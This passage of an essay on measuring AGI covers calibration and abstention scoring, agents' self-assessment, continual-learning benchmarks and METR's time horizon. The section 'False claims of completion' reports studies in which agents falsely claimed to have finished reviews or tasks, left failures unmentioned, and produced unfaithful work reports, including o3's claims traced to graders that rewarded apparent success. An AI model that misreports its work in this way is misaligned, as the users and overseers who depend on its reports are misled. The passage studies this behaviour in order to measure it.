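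Chollet proposed a different threshold in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. One new task of this kind would show that a system falls short. If test makers stopped finding such tasks, AGI might have arrived, or they might only have failed to think of one.

ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already associate the name ARC-AGI-4 with open-ended innovation. Their system, which combines a program based on logical rules with the 2025 competition's winning entry, scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This is higher than the previous year's winning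 score of 24%, but far below the 90.4% that Opus 5 achieved without the competition's limits on computing.

ARC Prize chooses tasks that current systems do poorly on, so a successor benchmark is likely to start with low scores even if those systems have become more general. Open-ended tasks would also need a different scoring rule, because counting actions works only when all test-takers have the same goal.

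## Testing whether a system knows its own limits

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require players to report how confident they are of winning, so a system that knew it was stuck would get the same score as one that thought it was about to finish. The difference matters at work, because a user can look for help if the system admits it couldn't do a task, but may stop checking if it says the task is done. Claude's false claims of victory at Wordle were a small example. DeepMind's researchers classify such self-knowledge as part of metacognition, but it includes at least four abilities, which need different tests.

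| Ability | What testers record | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence in an answer | A probability for each answer | Calibration error, Brier score, AUROC |
| Declining to answer | Whether the system answers or says it doesn't know | A score that deducts points for wrong answers |
| Predicting success before starting | A probability for each task, before any work | Average prediction minus actual success rate, AUROC |
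| Recognising failure afterwards | The system's final report and an independent record of what happened | Share of failures that it reports as successes |

### Calibration and discrimination

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. To check a model in the same way, testers ask for a confidence with each answer and sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group *k*, they compare the average stated confidence, confₖ, with the share of answers that were right, accₖ. If the group has nₖ of the N answers, two common summaries are:

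expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|

root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error = √[Σ (nₖ / N) × (confₖ − accₖ)²]

Suppose a system assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60 out of 100 right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores have no discrimination, meaning they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A user can't tell from the scores which 40 answers to check.

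The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. If pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer *i*, and oᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

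Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Lower scores are better. The system that always reports 60% confidence scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The table compares it with two invented systems that also get 60 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 54 of the 60 questions for which they report higher confidence and on 6 of the other 40.

| Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
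|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on 60 questions, 15% on 40 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 99% on 60 questions, 80% on 40 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.28 |

The system that gives probabilities of 99% or 80% has the worst Brier score, yet it is more useful than the one that always gives 60%. Anyone with a record of its past results could learn to read its 99% as 90% and its 80% as 15%. Converting the constant 60% wouldn't help, because every answer would still have the same probability.

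### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, and Scale AI ranks models on it by accuracy. Scale AI also publishes an RMS calibration error based on the confidence that models state. The first two columns of numbers below are Scale AI's results from February 2026, reproduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The last column is the calibration error that a hypothetical model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 88% confidence in every answer.

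| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always said 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 64% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 83% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

More accurate models have much lower calibration errors, with a correlation of −0.94, but this isn't strong evidence that self-knowledge improves with ability. When a model is almost always confident, getting more answers right is enough to lower its calibration error. Even the imaginary model, which has no self-knowledge, comes within eight points of every real result. Publishing each model's AUROC would show whether the stronger models also tend to be less confident when their answers are wrong.

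Errors in the answer key may make the models look more overconfident than they are. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct answer is marked as both wrong and overconfident.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, which is never lower than the zero for declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep making things up, because developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores and guessing raises those scores.

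Suppose two models can each correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. The second ranks higher, with 64% to the first's 60%, although it gave 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On the tenth, WildBench, an admission might still score less than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

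They propose that each question state how confident a model should be before it answers. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The expected score for answering is then:

expected score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3

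At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 75% it is zero, and at 90% it is 0.6. Under this rule, the honest model in the example would still score 60, but the guesser would fall to 64 − (3 × 36) = −44.

Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing that the penalty appear in the question and that established benchmarks adopt it. A separate honesty test would do little good if dozens of better-known tests still rewarded guessing.

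Their argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary scoring, but not that this is the main reason models guess. A model that follows a stated threshold in a test may also behave differently with users, who rarely state one.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in April 2026. The paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. In one condition, each model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

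This check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But when one point was subtracted for each wrong answer, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 but raised their scores under this penalty.

The researchers also told the models the scoring rule. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

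Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) suspect, as Kalai and colleagues do, that accuracy-based testing has contributed to models' unreliability. Their paper, *AA-Omniscience*, describes a test of the same name that covers factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test deducts one point for each wrong answer, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported at the launch in November 2025 that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The best net score rose to 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September.

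Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with a score of 54. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so this change probably doesn't explain the rise in the top score. Contamination from the public questions doesn't seem to explain it either, since 86 models did about equally well on public and private questions.

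The published figures are also enough to calculate how often some models answered wrongly. The last column shows the same answers scored with the three-point penalty.

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −5 |
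| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 (v1.1) | About 59% | About 5% | About 36% | 54 | About 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini is much better at declining to answer when it would be wrong. Models might decline more often if they were told that a mistake would lose them three points, so the scores in the last column may be too low for models that guess.

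However, a system that knows little can still decline often. In September, the lowest rate of wrong answers among questions a model failed to get right was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. In November, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, whose place below the top three implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. A test should therefore report both how much a system knows and how often it declines.

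### Predicting success on long tasks

Before giving a job to an agent, a manager needs an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running the same model estimated the first one's chance of success. The second agent could read the project's files but not run any code. It gave one estimate before the attempt and another after seeing the finished work.

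| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident. SWE-Bench Pro's overly strict tests may account for some of the gap between estimated and measured success. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix on 30% of the tasks, success rates would rise only to 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' estimates.

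Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help the models tell successes from failures. It may have made them worse at it, but the sample is too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code raises the reviewing agent's estimate of success. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an obscure browser setting. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy-looking solution that turned out to fail.

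Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, which suggests that they were finding real problems, although these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on both, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling failed attempts from successful ones.

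In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end of a task than at the start, and models trained to reason at length had no advantage. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

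The two studies found opposite changes in confidence during a task. In Barkan and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the fall was almost the same for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. The Sonnet models judged their own work, whereas in Kaddour and colleagues' study a separate agent judged the working agent's unfinished attempt. The models and tasks also differed, so it's unclear which difference explains the opposite results. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the errors may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

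### Decisions instead of self-reports

A model could learn to state probabilities, such as "90% sure", from the many people who write them, without learning when they apply. Researchers can avoid this problem by observing what a model does when it has to act on its confidence.

Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half, which meant that accepting or declining everything would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to decline more contracts after some failures, was accepting about half by the fifth contract, and made a growing profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

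Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cautious, and so made better use of its existing ability to tell which contracts it could fulfil, but that ability didn't improve. The models' choices also fitted the probabilities they stated, given their attitudes to risk, which is evidence that the stated probabilities reflected the estimates they acted on. The models made poor decisions because these estimates were too high.

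A sensible decision to decline doesn't prove self-knowledge. A question full of rare technical terms looks hard to anyone, so a model could decline it without using any knowledge of its own abilities. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tries to separate self-knowledge from reactions to visible difficulty. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or hands it over. The analysis removes the effect of visible signs of difficulty and checks whether the decisions still follow the model's own uncertainty, measured by how widely it spreads its probability among possible answers.

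In a variant called the Pass Game, decisions to pass followed the objective difficulty of the questions more closely than decisions to delegate did (a difference of 0.07 in AUROC). They also seemed to follow the model's own uncertainty less closely, though that difference was borderline. Tests that look almost the same can therefore differ in how much self-knowledge they require. A good test would include questions that are hard for most people but easy for the model, and the reverse.

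### False claims of completion

Agents' final reports are the easiest form of self-assessment to check, because software records everything an agent does. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and describe what their review had covered. The five settings included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full.

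In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. The agent falsely claimed that its review was complete in 53% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in only 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults the researchers planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

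Smyth and colleagues made the settings demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they refined the settings by testing Claude Opus. The percentages therefore don't apply to agents' work in general, but they show that current agents often give false reports even when nobody pressures them to or sabotages their tools.

An agent can also report its actions correctly but be wrong about the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents often declared success after only a brief look around. AI judges also mistook failures for successes because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion. A test of self-assessment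 therefore needs to check the apps or files themselves.

Coding agents make similar errors in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims in agents' reports and found that 235 of them, or 69%, overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to a different place from the one tracked in the user's request. The 69% is a share of the false claims, so it does not measure how often agents make them.

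### Habit or ability?

For calibration, critics would be largely right to object that these tests measure habits of speech, which developers can train, and reveal little about intelligence. Kaddour and colleagues applied a simple formula to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the work was finished, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The adjusted model was much like the system that always answers 60%, because the formula kept the estimates in the same order and so made the model no better at telling good work from bad.

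Training probably also affects whether agents admit failure. OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded work for looking successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' study, the newer GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews, compared with 73% for the Claude models. Each family ran in its own company's software, which may explain some of the gap.

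In that study, the agent's own record already contained the evidence that a file was unread. A false report could mean that the agent failed to use the record or that training had taught it to sound as if it had finished the work. Testers could tell these explanations apart by asking afterwards for a list of unopened files. An agent that gave a correct list would be able to use its record but not in the habit of doing so when it reports.

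The objection is weaker against discrimination, because a model can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones just by changing its tone. It needs information about the task and its own abilities. Even a mere habit of reporting failure matters for some definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and an agent whose reports need checking every time is less autonomous than one that reliably says when it has failed.

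### The human comparison

Overconfidence alone can't show that a system falls short of human intelligence, because people are overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated, though a few are very good. They also cite research on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

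But the comparison covers only short questions. None of the studies of long programming tasks had a human baseline, which Barkan and colleagues say would be far more expensive to collect. Professional programmers may also overestimate their chances of success, and people sometimes sign off documents they haven't read. Until someone measures how often people do these things, nobody can say what percentile an agent would reach among humans on this ability. For a company choosing an agent, the percentile may matter less than the error rate, since an agent can produce far more unread work in a day than a person can.

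### Does self-assessment improve with accuracy?

Separate tests are needed because better models don't automatically know their limits better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Every model will therefore sometimes need to decline to answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether models judge their own limits better as they become more capable. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. In Smyth and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol opened every file in 41% of runs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When they hadn't opened every file, Sol's reports were misleading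 95% of the time and Luna's 96%. Sol produced fewer misleading reports because it opened every file more often, but its reports were no more honest when it hadn't.

AA-Omniscience's rising scores don't settle the question either, because a model that learns more facts improves its net score even if it guesses as readily as before. A cleaner measure of restraint is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. By the figures above, that share was 86% for GPT-5.5 in April, 69% for Claude Fable 5.1 in November and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but neither had the highest net score.

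Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini scores higher once the penalty exceeds about half the credit for a right answer.

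## Testing whether learning lasts

Continual learning means learning new things after deployment and retaining them without forgetting old ones. A model that adapts only within a session may avoid a mistake for the rest of the conversation after a user corrects it, then repeat it the next day. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they start every task fresh. Even ARC-AGI-3 stops at the end of each game, so the runs in which Astra carried its reasoning forward don't show whether it would play better a week later.

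### Where a system can keep what it learns

*Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of linked professional assignments, comes with a simple way to describe the options. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) divides an agent into its weights θ, the numbers that training sets inside the model, and its stored state *s*, which covers everything it keeps outside them. An update rule U turns the old version and some new experience *e* into a new version:

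(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

The simplest form of stored state is the context, the text that the model reads with each request. If the whole history stays there, nobody has to decide which parts matter. But the context has a maximum size, and the model has to process it again for each request. If each of 100 jobs adds 10,000 words, the last request contains a million words. The context also disappears when the session ends unless other software saves it.

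External notes can last for years, and people can read and correct them. But they help only if the agent writes down the right lesson and finds it when it is relevant to a later task.

A model doesn't have to reread information stored in its weights, but changing the weights takes further training, which can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers showed in 1989 that a neural network trained on one task and then another could overwrite what it had learned from the first, a problem now known as catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen cites it as an example of neural network behavior regular enough for researchers to predict. Partial remedies include mixing old examples into the new training and training a small added part while leaving the main network unchanged.

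### Measuring transfer and forgetting

To measure retention, testers check every task after every stage of learning. Let A(i, j) be accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, with A(0, j) the accuracy before any learning. For T tasks learned in order, the usual measures are:

average accuracy = average of A(T, j) over all tasks

backward transfer = average of [A(T, j) − A(j, j)] over all tasks except the last

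forgetting = average of [best earlier accuracy on j − A(T, j)] over all tasks except the last

forward transfer = average of [A(j − 1, j) − A(0, j)] over all tasks except the first

Suppose a system learns two tasks, with these results:

| Stage | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 20% | 20% |
| After learning the first task | 80% | 30% |
| After learning the second task | 60% | 75% |

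Learning the second task lowered the score on the first from 80% to 60%, so backward transfer is −20 percentage points and forgetting is 20 points. Forward transfer is +10 points, because practice on the first task raised the score on the second from 20% to 30% before the system had studied it. The final average is 67.5%. A system that never scored above 60% on the first task could finish with the same average without forgetting anything, so a single test at the end isn't enough to measure forgetting.

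With more tasks, backward transfer and forgetting can differ. If the score on the first task had risen to 85% after the second stage and fallen to 60% after a third, backward transfer for that task would still be −20 points, but forgetting would be 25 points.

Bieger and colleagues also measure transfer by its effect on learning time. Suppose a system needs ten hours to learn a task from scratch, but only six if it has learned an easier one first. The easier task saves four hours. But if the easier task takes eight hours to learn, the total is 14 hours, and learning it first is worthwhile only if it is useful in its own right.

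### Equal final scores from different learning

A learning curve plots performance against experience. The three invented systems below all finish at 80%. The last column compares each system's average score with the score it would get if testers erased its memory before every round.

| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average | Average gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
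| Already skilled | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Fast learner | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40 points |
| Slow learner | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20 points |

The first system has the best average but learned nothing during the test. A rising curve alone doesn't prove learning either, since the later problems may be easier. To control for this, testers can erase the system's memory and compare its results on the same problems with and without its experience.

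### What memory adds on a stream of related tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) bases its scores on this comparison. It has six sequences of 12 to 120 related problems, 301 in all. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has cryptic labels, and it lists electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries on later questions.

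To combine the six sequences, they divide each system's gain by the most it could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. This is almost exactly the best result Asawa and colleagues found. The table compares different kinds of memory for the same model.

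| Model | Form of memory | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses long histories | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
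| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepad with these two models, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, Mem0 is slightly ahead of the full history, at 22.4% to 18.9%. The sequences are also short enough to favour keeping everything. An agent that worked for a year would have to discard or condense most of its history, so good notes would matter more.

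The average combines sequences with very different gains. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain in sales forecasting, but the top-ranked system gained little in poker, software repair or the analysis of medical studies. Some of the gain in the database sequence arose because scores without memory were often zero.

In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the original 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest models available then learn from experience.

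### A hard sequence without a reset

*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on longer work. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments for the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. In one task, a chip engineer first lists the bug fixes that affect a company's processor, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, and later adapts the fixes to the old design. Assignments have about 27 criteria on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. The models' weights stay fixed, but agents keep their notes from one task to the next.

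The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the median pass rate with two attempts fell from 62.5% on the first assignment to 8.3% on the fifth.

That fall may not show a failure to build on experience, because an agent reaches the fifth assignment only by passing the other four. An agent that neither learned nor forgot anything, and always had a 62.5% chance of passing, would finish all five in 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, of tasks. Later assignments also have more criteria, so an agent could be learning even if its pass rate stayed steady. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that measuring what agents retain between tasks would require a matched run that resets their memory before each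 task, and they don't report one. The 47.7% is therefore a good measure of how well an agent completes connected work, but it doesn't show how much of that performance comes from learning.

### New rules and outdated facts

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn from material it has just received. It is separate from *Continual Learning Bench*. Experts wrote or adapted 500 sets of material, such as the laws of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so prior knowledge was almost no help.

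Given the material, GPT-5.1 scored 23.7%, the highest of ten models. The average was 17.2%, and it fell to 11.8% on tasks that required finding laws in data or working within a simulated environment. These scores are from February 2026 and may understate what newer models can do. They also reflect strict marking, since a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would solve only about 24% of tasks.

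*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 12 existing methods of organising the material gave limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. On *CLBench-V*, a related test that includes images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1. Both benchmarks measure learning within a context, so a model could do well on them without retaining anything afterwards.

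Sometimes a system has to replace what it learned. Halfway through the database sequence, Asawa and colleagues renamed tables and changed data formats, so a correct note about prices could become wrong. They found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They split each system's gain into stability, which is the gain on the first problem after a change, before any new feedback, and plasticity, which is the gain on the problems that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

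Researchers use different tests for facts stored in a model's weights. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025) lists several, including zsRE and CounterFact, but notes that such simple tests usually measure one skill at a time. A model could pass one and still be unable to use the new fact in a long task.

### When notes make an agent worse

Remembering more can lower an agent's performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent did 12 rounds of code repairs in which the same families of problems recurred. Advice that helped with one family could hurt performance on another. When the agent retrieved only notes from the matching family, its average score was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than when it never updated its memory, so using the shared memory was slightly worse than adding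 no new notes.

*Memory as Belief* (2026) reports a similar problem. Several memory methods did worse than no memory on some tasks, possibly because they retrieved notes that resembled the task but didn't help with it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model kept rewriting its notes to condense them. The notes helped at first, but after enough rewriting the model did worse than without them. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, had warned that such memory aids could be brittle. This experiment supports their warning, though Cheng and colleagues' result shows that better filing can prevent some of the damage. A short test could miss the problem because it might end while the notes were still helping.

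### Are missing benchmarks part of the cause?

Nguyen suggests that a lack of strong benchmarks for continual learning may be part of the reason AI systems still can't do it over long periods. This is plausible because developers work on what benchmarks reward, as Kalai and colleagues argued in the case of guessing.

Earlier benchmarks had weaknesses. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) gives agents sequences of tasks with databases, operating systems and networks of facts. Asawa and colleagues object that it tests general skills such as writing database queries, so a stronger model could do better without learning anything during the test. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) introduced StuLife, which simulates a student's time at university and includes 160 exam tasks that test retention. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a use of StreamBench in which the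 agent gets the right answer after each attempt and is compared with the same model without memory, but few users could supply the right answer every time. *CLDyB* warns that tests of older methods, which update a model's weights, risk contamination and that fixed tests can oversimplify real conditions.

But missing benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and have had ways to measure it for years. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) tracked forgetting throughout training on standard image collections and found that most methods were unstable. If missing benchmarks are a large part of the explanation, scores on *Continual Learning Bench* should climb quickly once developers start working on it. Slow progress despite serious effort would point to technical obstacles instead.

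### Do external notes count as learning?

Many researchers would say that an agent learns if it keeps good notes and does its job better every month, even if its weights never change. *Continual Learning Exam* defines continual learning to include changes to notes, weights or both. Bieger and colleagues count memories as part of the system that adapts, and Nguyen's definition, adapting to new data over time without expensive retraining, doesn't mention weights. On this view, an agent learns if experience produces a lasting improvement. We would likewise say that a nurse had learned a ward's routines even if she kept some of them in a notebook.

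A sceptic can answer that the nurse's brain has changed as well. The agent's model is the same on its hundredth day as on its first, and it can use its own notes no better than a stranger's. The agent can therefore keep only lessons that it can write down and later fit into its context. An experienced mechanic can often hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound, and notes might never give an agent that kind of skill.

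Where a system stores information doesn't show whether it has memorised an answer or learned a general rule, because weights and notes can each hold either. A better test would give the same experience to three copies of a model: one that keeps notes, one that updates its weights, and one that testers reset after every task. Testers would then give all three repeated problems, new problems that follow the same hidden rules, and tasks that need hard-to-describe skills. They would repeat the comparison after thousands of tasks.

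If notes helped only with repeated problems, they would just be a way to store and look up earlier solutions. If they also helped with new problems but fell well behind updated weights on the wordless skills, the sceptic would be right about an important limit. If they matched updated weights on everything, and the updated weights clearly beat the reset copy, the remaining disagreement would be about what "learning" means.

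Nobody has settled this yet. Asawa and colleagues tested no systems that update their weights, though they hope to add some. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a related experiment that gives one agent's notes to other models and compares each model's results with the notes to its results without memory. A gain would show that the notes contain knowledge other models can use, but not what the notes leave out. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates checks on retrieving a memory from checks on whether performance improves.

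The results so far suggest that stored text can support real learning, at least on a small scale. In the database sequence, agents used what they had found earlier to answer different questions, not just to look up old answers. How far this counts toward AGI depends on the definition. An agent that relied on notes could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if it did the work well. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, so a notes-only system would fall short if there were a single common skill that notes couldn't support.

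## Whether scores predict performance in real work

Systems with higher benchmark scores should also do better at work that no benchmark included if the scores reflect a general ability, but their advantage should shrink in such work if the scores mostly reflect preparation for tests. Evidence about real work could therefore count against either side of the debate, and more of it is available now that some companies leave much of their programming to agents.

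### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates it:

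1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a task as long as the horizon has odds of 1, or a 50% chance of success.

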